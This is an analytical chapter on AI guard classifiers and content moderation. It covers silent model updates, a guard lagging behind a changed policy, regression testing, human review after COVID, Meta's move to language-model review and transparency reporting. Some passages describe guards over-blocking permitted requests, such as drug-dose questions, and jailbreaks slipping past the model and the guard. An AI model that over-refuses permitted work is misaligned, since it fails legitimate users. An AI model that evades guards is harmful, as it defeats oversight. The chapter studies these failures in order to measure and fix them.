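A vendor that can change a model silently doesn't necessarily do so. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) sent 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues to OpenAI's moderation service every week during the summer of 2025. Its verdicts stayed constant between publicly available updates. The researchers also had results from an older version, and across all the results, the verdict changed for 92 pages, probably mostly because of the change of version. That is more than the roughly 75 pages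 the service flagged in total, so an update that barely changes the overall flag rate can still change many individual decisions.

A dated model name may not guarantee that behavior stays the same either. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked a dated version of GPT-4.1 to make startup investments in September 2025 and again a year later, with 5,400 calls each time. In 2025, the model gave more money to founders with French names than to founders with white American names, but a year later it didn't. The overall pattern of preferences changed significantly, but no single preference did under the strictest test, and the 2025 responses included no record of which model had produced them. This is suggestive evidence about a general-purpose model, and nobody has published a similar test of a guard. Facchini also found that AI companies promise between zero and six months' notice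 before changing or retiring a model, and that they missed their deadlines in both cases that could be checked.

A business that runs an open-weight guard on its own computers doesn't have this problem, because the model file stays the same until someone replaces it. The drawback is that the guard isn't updated for new slurs or attacks in the meantime.

If a guard takes a written policy as input, adding a sentence to that policy can change how the guard classifies content without any retraining. If the number of blocks doubles the following week and nobody kept the earlier text, the team can't tell whether the new sentence or a wave of attacks caused the increase.

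Guard models have to adapt to new kinds of harm, much as social-media classifiers have to adapt to new slurs. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* argues that a single all-purpose guard adapts slowly because full retraining is expensive. On the paper's 15 categories, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 classified 70% of items correctly as published and 88% after further training on those categories. The gap shows how much accuracy a guard can lose on categories it was not trained on, though it probably reflects different definitions of familiar harms as much as new harms.

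*LiSA* (2026) proposes a faster way to adapt a guard. The guard stays fixed, but the developer uses users' corrections to update a separate memory of rules that guides its decisions. Because chatbot users mostly report over-blocking, this memory would probably make the guard more lenient over time unless the developer adds reports from investigators.

Finally, researchers can use a guard as a judge, for example by counting how many of a chatbot's answers it flags. Replacing the judge can then change the result, as it did with Perspective. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this with language models that score research proposals. They had the old and new versions of three models score the same proposals and found three different kinds of change:

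| Type of change | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| All scores shift, but the order mostly holds | Qwen became more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation | Recalibrate the old scores |
| Items trade places | No model was a pure case, though every update reordered some proposals | Score everything again |
| Nearly everything gets the same score | Mistral gave 93% of 300 proposals one score | Don't adopt the new version |

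Mistral's new version still wrote a specific comment on each proposal, so someone reading its explanations wouldn't have noticed a problem. Its scores collapsed only on research proposals, and on code reviews they still separated good from bad. A guard's developer can't assume that a new version works on medical questions just because it works on insults.

### How a guard can keep enforcing an old policy

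A company usually trains its language model and its guard on different data and at different times. Suppose it revises its behavior policy in March to permit frank discussion of drug doses with people who use drugs, and trains the new policy into the model it releases in April. Nobody retrains the guard, which learned from examples labeled the previous year, when the policy forbade such discussion. In May, a user asks about a dose. The model would answer, but the guard blocks the request or passes it to a weaker model. Only a test of the whole system would reveal the problem, because the published policy permits the answer and the model gives it when tested with its filters off.

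The opposite case is more dangerous and harder to notice. If the March policy forbids something new, the April model refuses it but the guard lets it through. Ordinary users see correct refusals. The company believes it has two layers of protection for the new category when it has one, and may find out only when a jailbreak gets past the model.

The closest measurements come from Dai and colleagues, who also asked OpenAI's models to repeat the Wikipedia pages. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of them and its successor GPT-5 refused 1.2%, while the moderation service continued to flag 2.4%. The drop in refusals is weak evidence that the policy had become more permissive, because 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, compared with 5% of GPT-5's. Without those, both models refused about 1.2%. However, the stated reasons are not reliable, since GPT-4.1 repeated hundreds of longer pages.

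The results are clearer for pages on topics that are politically sensitive in China. GPT-4.1 refused 4.9% of these pages and GPT-5 only 0.4%, while the moderation service flagged 5.2%, most often for violence. The service apparently flagged descriptions of violence in pages such as a history of a peasant rebellion, even though OpenAI describes the service as allowing neutral depictions of violence. A company that used this service to screen pages before sending them to GPT-5 would block about 13 times as many of them as GPT-5 refused.

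Retraining the guard doesn't guarantee that it learns the new policy. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard whose developers retrain it from scratch each round on all the examples kept from earlier rounds. This protects against catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills while learning new ones. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) raises this risk for moderation models whose policies change. But when the policy changes, the old examples still carry the old labels. The developers have to find and relabel every example the change affects, or the guard will learn both policies at once.

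A guard that takes its policy as text is easier to update, but someone still has to revise the text. The company also has to decide whether one document governs both the guard and the model it protects. Anthropic's biology classifier for Fable 5 has its own constitution, which the company rewrote separately in August. Separate documents let a company deliberately set a wider safety margin for the guard, but they also make it easier for unintended differences to develop.

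### Releasing a new version

To handle similar problems, software developers have long used version numbers and regression tests, which check that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. A release procedure for a guard can include both.

The first step is to give each combination of model, policy text and threshold a version number and store it with every verdict, because changing any of the three changes what the guard blocks. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guard for AI agents that keeps the policy staff can edit separate from the one in use. Putting a policy into service creates a snapshot that later edits don't affect.

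Next, the developer runs the new version on a fixed test set. The set needs borderline cases, such as a nurse asking about a lethal dose, along with past attacks and past mistakes, because almost any version gets easy items right. If the policy has changed, people must first mark which items now have a different correct answer. Otherwise the new version will lose points for following the new rule. Running each item several times also helps. When Dai and colleagues repeated one request 100 times, GPT-4.1 refused 75 times, although it had never refused that page in the regular checks.

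Zhang and Yang needed only about 200 calls on fixed items to identify the kind of change. Such a small set can't measure a low false positive rate. If the rate doubled from 0.5% to 1%, a test with 200 harmless items would produce two false alarms on average instead of one. Hand-picked items can also exaggerate a change. Google's Gemma became stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on the fixed items but by only 0.11 on a wider pool, and the smaller shift could be chance.

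The developer therefore also needs to try the new version on real traffic. In a shadow run, the old version keeps making the decisions while the new one scores the same requests without affecting them. Here is an invented result for a million requests:

| | New version flags | New version passes |
|---|---|---|
| Old version flags | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Old version passes | 2,000 | 993,000 |

Both versions flag 5,000 requests, so a chart of the flag rate would show no change, but they disagree on 4,000 requests. Reviewers can concentrate on those. Suppose they find 10 violations among the 2,000 that only the old version flagged, and 25 among the 2,000 that only the new version flagged. The new version then catches 15 more violations and wrongly flags 15 fewer harmless requests. This comparison works even when violations are rare and nobody knows how many there are in total. It can't measure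 how many violations both versions miss, because those are among the 993,000 requests that neither version flagged and nobody reads.

Before looking at the results, the developer should set limits for each language and social group as well as for the average, because the average can improve while one group's results get worse. *Persona Guardrail* also sets its acceptance thresholds in advance, but for security, usefulness, reliability and speed. If a candidate fails, the old policy stays in place.

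If the new version passes, the developer can release it to a small share of users first and keep the old one ready. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a bug that more than doubled false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. Tests before release can miss such a fault, so even an experienced company has to monitor errors afterward and be able to switch back.

The last step is a changelog that gives the date, the version number, the reason for the change and its effect on the test set. EleutherAI, a research group, keeps a similar record for its widely used evaluation software. When a change would make old and new results incomparable, contributors raise the test's version number and record what they changed. A moderation log entry could be as short as "version 14, August 7, narrower biology rule, fewer flags on clinical questions". Dai and colleagues had to guess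 why GPT-5 began refusing two pages about abortion in September 2025, the same week Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion medication. A dated entry could have shown them whether OpenAI had changed anything.

### Whether attackers make silence necessary

Developers have a serious objection to all this. People are trying to get past a guard, and a known jailbreak keeps working while the fix is being tested. If an update is announced in advance, attackers have reason to hurry, and they can infer from a detailed changelog which methods the company has and hasn't discovered. Perspective had to change for a related reason, because slurs and coded language kept evolving. If the classifier had been frozen, researchers would have had consistent scores that became less and less accurate.

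The strongest part of the objection is about speed. When a single method opens up dangerous capabilities, a company should block it first and measure the side effects later. But there are side effects. Anthropic's quick fix for the Amazon researchers' method, for example, flagged harmless coding more often. An emergency update could expire after, say, two weeks unless the company has tested it properly.

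Speed and testing also conflict less than they once did, because software can run most of the tests. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, the guard must pass tests on both the new attack and all earlier ones before it goes into service, and the system tries to repair any version that fails. Human review of disagreements takes longer, but a developer in a hurry could do it after the release.

The case for keeping updates secret is weaker. Attackers learn about an update when their method stops working, often within hours, so publishing a version number gives them little new information. It does help a hospital whose questions suddenly get blocked, or a researcher whose results no longer match last month's, because they have no other way to learn that the classifier has changed. A company can publish the version number and the update's overall effect immediately, and withhold the description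 of the attack until the fix has proved reliable.

Whether a company should keep old versions available to researchers depends on what the classifier guards against. Jigsaw could have offered a frozen Perspective for research alongside the current one with little harm, since the worst outcome was a rude comment. A frozen copy of a guard against biological weapons would let attackers practice without facing the company's current defenses, and a method that beats the old version may well beat the new one. For such guards, a company could instead keep the old versions private, rescore researchers' text on request and publish each version's results on a fixed test set. Researchers would still depend on the vendor, but they could tell whether a change in their results came from the chatbot or from the guard.

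## Human review behind the classifier

A shadow run shows where two versions of a classifier disagree, but a platform's human reviewers have to decide which version was right. They also decide cases the classifier can't settle and correct its mistakes when users appeal. The company uses their decisions as labels to measure the classifier's errors and train the next version.

In spring 2020, COVID-19 left several large platforms without most of their reviewers within weeks. Figures the platforms later published help show how much each of these jobs mattered.

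### When the reviewers went home

At YouTube, software normally flags videos and people check them. Every quarter, reviewers clear millions of flagged videos that break no rule. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes the choice the company faced when few reviewers could work. YouTube could flag only as many videos as the remaining staff could check, which would leave more violations online, or let the software remove videos nobody had looked at. It chose the second option and knowingly accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety.

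YouTube's removals nearly doubled in one quarter after it shifted away from human moderators, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020). TheWrap reported in *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* that appeals also nearly doubled.

| YouTube | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
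| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | about 40,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

People who know they broke a rule seldom appeal, so the 50% overturn rate doesn't mean that half of all removals were wrong. YouTube probably made more than 161,000 mistakes, though, since many people don't appeal even when they are right. If half of all removals had been wrong, the total would be about 5.7 million videos. The true number is probably between these two figures, and appeals alone can't narrow the range.

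The share of removals that people appealed hardly changed, even though appeals had become twice as likely to succeed. A company that tracked only the appeal rate would have missed the drop in accuracy.

These figures don't isolate the effect of losing reviewers, because YouTube also chose to remove videos more broadly. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. To limit the harm from mistaken removals, YouTube usually gave no strike for a video that software had removed without human review. This fits the earlier rule that a milder response requires less certainty.

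At Facebook, software could replace people for some rules but not for others. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, explained that the company relied heavily on people to review posts about suicide and child exploitation, and to improve the technology that finds copies of such posts. The figures below show the difference on Instagram, which Facebook owned. They come from Rosen, Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) and Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020).

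| Posts Instagram acted on in 2020 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury | 1.3 million | 277,000 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation | about 1 million | 481,000 | 1.0 million |
| Hate speech | 809,000 | 3.2 million | 6.5 million |

The number of self-injury posts acted on fell by almost 80%, then recovered a quarter later as reviewers returned. A real drop in such posts could explain this only if it had reversed at the same time. Action on hate speech rose because Facebook had extended its automatic detection in English and Spanish. The evidence from Facebook's main site is weaker, because action on self-injury there fell from 5 million posts to 1.7 million in the first quarter, which was mostly over before the reviewers left. It then fell to 911,000.

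Facebook also could not calculate the prevalence of violent content or nudity that spring, because it had put its remaining capacity into removing harmful posts. The company therefore knew least about its error rates at the time they had probably changed most.

### Appeals as an error signal

Facebook and Instagram mostly stopped reviewing appeals that spring. Users could still say they disagreed, but Facebook warned them that it probably wouldn't review the post again.

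The digital-rights group EFF compared how many posts Instagram restored in two quarters after removing them as terrorist content. In the first quarter, users appealed about 8,100 removals, and Instagram restored 500 posts after an appeal and another 190 on its own initiative. In the second quarter, it removed nearly as many posts but heard no appeals and restored 70. For child nudity and exploitation, restorations fell from 16,200, all after appeals, to 10. EFF concludes that many wrongly removed posts stayed down and points out that posts removed as terrorism can include evidence of war crimes.

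That is the most likely explanation for Instagram, since its classifiers are unlikely to have become almost perfect in three months. But on Facebook's main site, even without processing appeals, the company restored 533,000 posts that it had removed as terrorist content, up from 199,200 the quarter before. Rosen wrote that staff had looked at many of the disagreements users registered, which may account for some of the restored posts. A single faulty rule that removed a large batch of posts could account for many more. A company can therefore find some of its mistakes without appeals, at least when many posts are wrongly removed together, but isolated mistakes are harder to find unless the person affected complains.

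Appeals also reveal only over-blocking, so a platform needs reports from other users, or its own checks, to learn what it missed.

### Whether people are a good standard

Dave Willner, one of Facebook's first moderators and later head of trust and safety at OpenAI, argued in a 2024 talk at Harvard that people are bad at sorting content, however good the rules are (published in *Transcript* with an introduction by Iyer, 2024). The case for human review depends on reviewers usually being right, and Willner thinks they are often wrong.

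A reviewer may make a thousand decisions a day. Most of the material is dull, but some is traumatic. Willner thinks a usable policy can be only about five or six pages long, because nobody can apply a hundred-page document at that speed. Reviewers read the rules, form a rough idea of them, and rely on that idea until a manager corrects them. The pay is poor, so people leave. At Airbnb, where Willner also worked, outsourced reviewers stayed about nine months on average, so the company was always training new ones.

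Reviewers also interpret seemingly obvious words differently. When Facebook first outsourced nudity moderation to India, its rules required reviewers to remove anything else that was "sexually explicit", and the reviewers began removing photos of people kissing and holding hands.

Willner says Facebook asked 12 employees with a year's experience to decide separately which images to report to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse imagery. They agreed about 40% of the time.

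Willner didn't specify whether all 12 had to agree, which greatly affects what the 40% figure means. If each person independently makes the right decision with probability p, all 12 will be right with probability p¹², which equals 40% when p is about 93%. At least one of the 12 would then be wrong on most images, but their majority vote would almost always be right. If 40% was instead the agreement between pairs of reviewers, their judgments were close to useless. The same caution applies to the Cisco annotators who failed to agree unanimously on 30% of harmful requests, although there were only three of them.

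Older classifiers learn to predict what a reviewer would decide, so they repeat reviewers' mistakes. Willner's alternative is a language model that reads the policy and applies it to each post. With GPT-4, Willner and a few engineers needed only a week or two to get the model to agree with more than 90% of Willner's decisions. This shows that a model can learn to follow one expert's reading of a policy, which is useful to a company that trusts the expert, but it doesn't show that the expert's decisions were right.

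Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?* (2024) replied by citing OpenAI's own 2023 test, in which GPT-4 did about as well as lightly trained people but worse than experienced, well-trained moderators. It argues that the platforms got poor decisions because they outsourced the work to companies with every incentive to hold down pay, when they could have hired moderators directly, paid them more and offered them careers. GPT-4 is now an old model, so this result is weak evidence about current ones. But the test does show that training and experience make a large difference, and Willner's complaints about turnover and pay support the same conclusion.

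Willner also makes a moral argument for automation. Counseling, breaks and better pay make the job safer, but Willner compares them to a better radiation suit for work that a robot could do. A similar objection applies to recruiting reviewers from groups that abuse targets, as some researchers propose for dialect and reclaimed slurs, because it asks the victims of abusive speech to spend their days reading it. Automation doesn't remove all of this work, though, because guard layers have also depended on people to read and label such text. Just Security cites a January 2023 TIME investigation, which found that OpenAI had used an outsourcing firm in Kenya to label tens of thousands of texts, some of them describing child abuse, murder and torture. Those labels helped train a filter for OpenAI's models.

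### Meta replaces reviewers with language models

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would move content enforcement to more advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools are built on language models and that the contractors include Accenture. People will still make the decisions Meta considers riskiest, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

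The change has happened faster than "the next few years" suggests. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in June that language models had already taken over half of all requests for human review. Meta planned to raise this to 90% for certain types of content by the end of the year. The plan concerned tasks, although the headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, presents the figure as a share of staff.

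In Meta's internal tests, the models made 13% fewer errors than people on average and found 10% more violations. If reviewers are wrong about 10 posts in 100, the models would be wrong about 8.7, which is a modest gain. The models also cost far less, and the Financial Times's sources believed that savings were the main motive, which Meta denies. Results for particular problems were better. An early system found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Some employees told the newspaper that the rollout was too fast, that the models had blocked harmless posts, and that Meta lacked good measures of their performance, all of which Meta rejects.

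Language coverage may improve most. Meta's systems previously covered about 80 languages, and the company says the new ones work in languages spoken by 98% of people online. It can also add capacity in any language when a crisis begins, which it could not do with Arabic and Hebrew reviewers in May 2021. But a model can accept text in a language without judging it well, and Meta's announcement includes no error rates by language. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* warns companies against relying on overall test results that give English too much weight. For example, it questions whether a model trained mostly on machine-translated English can recognize jokes in Amharic.

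The Oversight Board's leaders welcomed the plan with reservations. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues expect fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users and less traumatic work for reviewers if the plan succeeds. They worry about sarcasm and coded language, invented facts, built-in biases and fast-moving crises. They want regular audits based on real decisions, publication of Meta's test results, and independent oversight, which they offer the Board to provide. In October, the Board announced a study of the new system, based partly on early, confidential access to it. The Board has asked the public how such systems should route posts to human reviewers.

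An older Board case shows why routing matters. Instagram's nudity classifier had removed a Brazilian post about breast cancer symptoms, and the Board asked Meta to make better use of the text in such images. After Meta made the change, Instagram sent reviewers about 2,500 posts in 30 days that it would previously have removed outright. That is a tiny number for Instagram, but removing even a few health warnings can do real harm.

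The move also affects where future labels come from. Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' decisions in appeals, and people will make fewer of those decisions as models take over. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company compares each model with its most experienced reviewers before deployment. A small group of experts may well provide better labels than thousands of contractors who leave after nine months. The risk is greater in measurement, where Meta's use of AI could bring back the circularity seen with Perspective. If similar models enforce a rule and estimate prevalence, both may miss the same new code word, and only people who label a sample independently would notice the error.

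### Hard cases and appeals in a guard layer

A guard layer has to decide while the user waits, so a person can't settle an unclear request the way a moderator settles an unclear post. A user who asks about a drug interaction won't wait until tomorrow for the answer. Speed is a bigger obstacle than the cost of reviewers. Suppose a chatbot gets 100 million requests a day and its guard flags 0.05% of them, the rate of Anthropic's newest system in its trial. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each flag can read 96 in an eight-hour day, so about 520 people could read all 50,000. Large platforms have employed thousands of moderators.

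Reviewers would also need different skills, because most adults can recognize nudity but few can tell whether a question about a virus would help someone make a weapon.

Human review of hard cases therefore partly carries over to language models. It suits decisions that can wait, such as whether to ban an account or give a laboratory looser safeguards, and Meta is keeping people for similar decisions. Agents are an intermediate case, because a paused agent often asks its own user to decide. That user is available immediately and knows the task, but is a poor reviewer. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers caught fewer than 14% of the dangerous commands they saw.

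Social-media appeals are also only a partial model for chatbots. A video that YouTube reinstates after a week can still reach its audience. A late answer from a chatbot is often useless, and a user who gets a refusal can usually rephrase the question in seconds. Appeals are also riskier for chatbots, because the company can't take back a weapon design that a reviewer wrongly released.

A developer can still use complaints to find errors. It could add a button to the fallback notice that lets users mark a request as harmless, then have experts read some of the marked requests. As with YouTube's appeals, these would include a larger share of mistaken blocks than flagged requests overall, and attackers would press the button too. The reviews would still show which kinds of harmless request the guard gets wrong. Complaints won't reveal missed violations, so the developer has to look for those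 itself.

### Estimating errors from a sample

The direct way to measure errors is to have people label a random sample. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen flags and find 20 real violations. The estimated precision is 2%. For a share p in a sample of n items, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98/1,000) ≈ 0.9 percentage points,

so the true precision is probably between 1.1% and 2.9%. A few reviewers could do this in about a week.

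Measuring what the guard misses is much harder. If one unflagged request in 10,000 is a violation, a random sample of 10,000 contains one on average and none 37% of the time. A sample with no violations is also consistent with a rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, or roughly 300 missed violations per million requests. The guard in the earlier million-request example caught 95 violations, so a company that found none in its sample could not tell whether the guard's recall was about 24%, with 300 misses, or 100%, with no misses.

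Reviewers' mistakes make this worse. If they wrongly call 1% of harmless requests violations, they would report about 100 false violations in the unflagged sample, along with perhaps one real one. In the sample of flags, reviewers who are right 95% of the time would recognize 19 of the 20 violations but also mislabel 49 of the 980 harmless requests. They would report 68 violations, and the company would put precision at 6.8% instead of 2%. This error is far larger than the 0.9-point margin, and a bigger sample wouldn't reduce it.

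If two reviewers label each flag separately and a violation counts only when both find one, they would report about 18 real violations and two or three false ones, bringing the estimate back to about 2%. This assumes that their mistakes are independent, but two people who misread an ambiguous rule in the same way will make the same mistake.

A company can also look for missed violations among the unflagged requests with the highest scores, where they are most likely. Suppose a million unflagged requests contain 50 violations, 40 of them among the 10,000 requests with the highest scores. Reviewers who read a random 2,000 of those 10,000 would find about 8 violations and could multiply by 5 to estimate the 40. A random 2,000 from the whole million would contain 0.1 on average. Reviewers who sample only the high scores would still miss the 10 lower-scoring violations, which are likely to include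 new jailbreaks that the guard doesn't recognize at all.

Guard layers need human labels as much as platforms do, and arguably more, because their operators have fewer other ways to find errors. But human review of conversations raises a privacy problem that platforms mostly avoid because many of their posts are already public. A sample of unflagged conversations consists almost entirely of private exchanges with people who did nothing wrong.

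### Who keeps the conversations

Reviewers can't check a conversation that the company has deleted. Before June 2026, some of Anthropic's business customers had zero data retention agreements, so Anthropic didn't keep their requests or the answers. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic began to require 30 days of storage for everyone.

Anthropic added limits on who could view the stored data. It says the system keeps a log, which reviewers can't alter, of every time someone opens the data. The system deletes the data after 30 days unless automated safety systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

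Many customers objected anyway. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that businesses complained the rule made it hard to use the best models with sensitive information. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because the retention requirement would have left its secret test questions on Anthropic's servers.

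Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards when it released Fable 5.1 in September. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* quotes the company as saying that the data sits in cloud storage that the customer controls entirely. Willing's headline is somewhat overstated, since the 30-day rule still applies by default. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* states that a customer without data retention can't use Fable 5.1 unless Anthropic has expressly authorized it.

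Customer-held storage should still let software look for attacks spread over many requests, but it is less suitable for human review. If Anthropic's staff can't open the stored conversations, they can't label a random sample of them, and the company will have to measure its error rates on other customers, who probably differ in ways that matter. Hospitals, banks and law firms have the strongest reasons to hold their own data, and a guard might wrongly flag a hospital's questions about toxic doses. The customer's own staff could label a sample and send Anthropic only the totals, but the customer would have less interest in reporting misuse by its employees than in reporting false alarms.

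### Reporting a user to the authorities

Sometimes a reviewer finds something that blocking can't fix. The most common case on platforms is child sexual exploitation, which Meta reported to NCMEC more than 2.6 million times in the last quarter of 2025. Over 2 million of those reports were about photos and videos that people had shared or reshared, which software can often match to known images. More than 660,000 were about inappropriate contact with children, and for those someone has to interpret a conversation.

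Threats of violence require even more interpretation, because the reviewer has to predict what a person will do. In 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged the ChatGPT account of the person who went on to carry out the February 2026 attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account, and the company banned it. OpenAI said after the attack that it had considered telling the police but had decided that the account didn't show a credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone. Detection and review had both worked, so the dispute was over what the company should have done next.

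Reviewers have the same difficulty with rare violence as a classifier has with rare misuse. Suppose a company bans 10,000 people a year for violent content, and two of them would go on to attack someone. Reviewers who report 90% of the dangerous users and 5% of the rest would give the police about 500 names, probably including both attackers. Most of the others would have written violent fiction, vented after an argument or described thoughts that frightened them. Some people who need help will stop asking for it if they expect a visit from the police.

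But a report to the police is less severe than an arrest, so it needs less certainty. The police may know about earlier incidents or access to guns, while the company knows only what the user typed. Five hundred names a year, spread over many police forces, might be manageable. Requiring an imminent plan also excludes people who are dangerous but not yet ready to act, and a chat is poor evidence of when someone will act. A company that bans a user for planning violence has already concluded that something is seriously wrong. After the ban, it can no longer see what that person does.

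## Transparency reports and outside audits

Users banned by an AI company can't tell how many others it banned or how many of those bans were mistakes. Social-media users were in the same position until campaigners and governments pressed platforms to publish figures. The early figures were often misleading, and it took years to work out which ones were useful. AI companies now publish some of the same figures, mostly the less useful ones.

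### What platforms came to publish

In 2010 Google began publishing a transparency report that counted requests from governments, but platforms published little about how they enforced their own rules until 2018. In the Santa Clara Principles, drawn up that year, academics and civil-liberties groups asked companies to publish how many posts and accounts they acted on, tell each affected user the reason, and offer an appeal. Facebook and YouTube released their first enforcement reports that spring. A 2021 revision added a request for the accuracy of automated systems, including differences between languages.

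Germany made some reporting compulsory with its Network Enforcement Act of 2017, known as NetzDG. Large social networks had to remove plainly illegal content within 24 hours of a complaint, and those with more than 100 complaints a year had to report on them twice a year. For the first half of 2018, YouTube and Twitter each reported more than 200,000 complaints, while Facebook reported 886. Facebook's figure was low mainly because it had put its NetzDG form where few users would find it and left out most complaints made through the ordinary report button, not because it had so little illegal content. In 2019 the German authorities fined the company 2 million euros for incomplete reporting.

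The European Union's Digital Services Act has since largely replaced the German law. It has applied to the largest services since August 2023 and to others since February 2024. It requires companies to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also report accuracy separately for each of the EU's official languages, which include Maltese but not Arabic or Turkish.

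The Act doesn't define accuracy, and the choice of measure can greatly change the result. Suppose software removes 1,000 posts, 300 of them by mistake, and 50 users appeal and 40 win. The platform would get an error rate of 4% if it divided successful appeals by removals, but about 30% if it had people check a random sample of removals.

### Removal counts, proactive rates and prevalence

The number of removals is easy to publish but hard to interpret. Suppose users post a million items each quarter, and removals double from 10,000 one quarter to 20,000 the next. There are three possible reasons for the increase.

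| | Violations posted | Correct removals | Wrong removals | Violations among remaining posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 20,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 1.1% |
| Second quarter, if abuse doubled | 40,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 2.2% |
| Second quarter, if the classifier improved | 20,000 | 19,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Second quarter, if the platform lowered its threshold | 20,000 | 12,000 | 8,000 | 0.8% |

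The total number of removals is the same in all three cases. The last column, the prevalence of violations after moderation, shows whether users see more or less abuse than before. It doesn't show how many harmless posts the platform took down, so a platform that published only prevalence could present the lower threshold as an improvement. Readers also need the precision of removals, which is 60% with the lower threshold and 95% with the better classifier.

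Platforms have also promoted the proactive rate, which is the percentage of the violations they acted on that they found before any user reported them. Suppose software finds 950 violating posts, users report another 50, and 9,000 more stay up unreported. The proactive rate is 95%, although the platform has acted on only 10% of the violations. If the platform makes the report button harder to find and users report only 10 posts, the rate rises to 99%.

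Facebook's own figures differed almost this much. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed internal documents in which staff estimated that the company might act on as little as 3–5% of hate speech, while its public proactive rate was about 97%. Facebook replied that prevalence was the better measure, and that hate speech made up about 5 in every 10,000 views. All three figures could be accurate, because a platform can leave most hateful posts up while showing them to few people.

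The proactive rate, the share of violations acted on that the company found before anyone reported them, would be nearly useless for a guard layer. Hardly anyone except the user sees a chat, so there would be few reports, and the rate would be close to 100% however many violations the guard missed. Prevalence, the share of all content that violates policy, is more useful for common problems such as harassment than for bioweapons requests, which are too rare to measure by random sampling.

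### The EU's database of moderation decisions

The Digital Services Act also requires online platforms to submit a statement of reasons for each moderation decision to a public database. The platform records which rule it applied, what it did to the post or account, and whether software detected the violation or made the decision.

*The DSA's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) compared all 353 million records that the eight largest social-media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days with the platforms' own transparency reports. It found many inconsistencies, most of them in the records from X. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 131 million records from November 2023 and concluded that the format left platforms too much discretion. For example, a platform could file a removal under the vague category "scope of platform service".

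The database also omits the posts themselves. Researchers can use it to study how quickly a platform acts or how much it automates, but they can't check whether a decision was right. A similar database for guard layers would have the same fault, and adding the blocked requests would expose private conversations.

### What AI companies report

Anthropic publishes half-yearly counts on its Transparency Hub. The table adds two percentages calculated from them.

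| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 11% |

Anthropic reported almost eight times as many bans in the first half of 2026 as in the previous half-year, and about 25 times as many overturned bans, up from 1,700. About the same share of banned users appealed, but their appeals were three times as likely to succeed. YouTube's figures followed the same pattern in 2020, when software replaced many of its reviewers.

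Anthropic's report doesn't explain the rise. The company's detection may have become less accurate, or its staff may have become more willing to restore accounts. The ban counts also don't measure how well its guard classifiers work, because Anthropic bans accounts for other reasons too, such as signing up from an unsupported country. One large group of fake accounts could produce millions of bans, and most blocked requests don't lead to a ban.

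Overturn rates are also hard to compare between companies. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* shows that Tumblr, the company's blogging site, approved 42% of users' appeals in the second half of 2025. That figure includes decisions about single posts, where users have more room to argue about context, so it isn't evidence that Tumblr makes four times as many mistakes as Anthropic.

Anthropic's child-safety figures are more specific. Of its 15,079 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from matching uploads to known images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. These figures show how many reports came from the classifier, but not how often it was wrong.

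OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the same half-year and 794 government requests for user data. It has no headline count of bans or appeals, though OpenAI publishes moderation and complaint data separately in its European reports.

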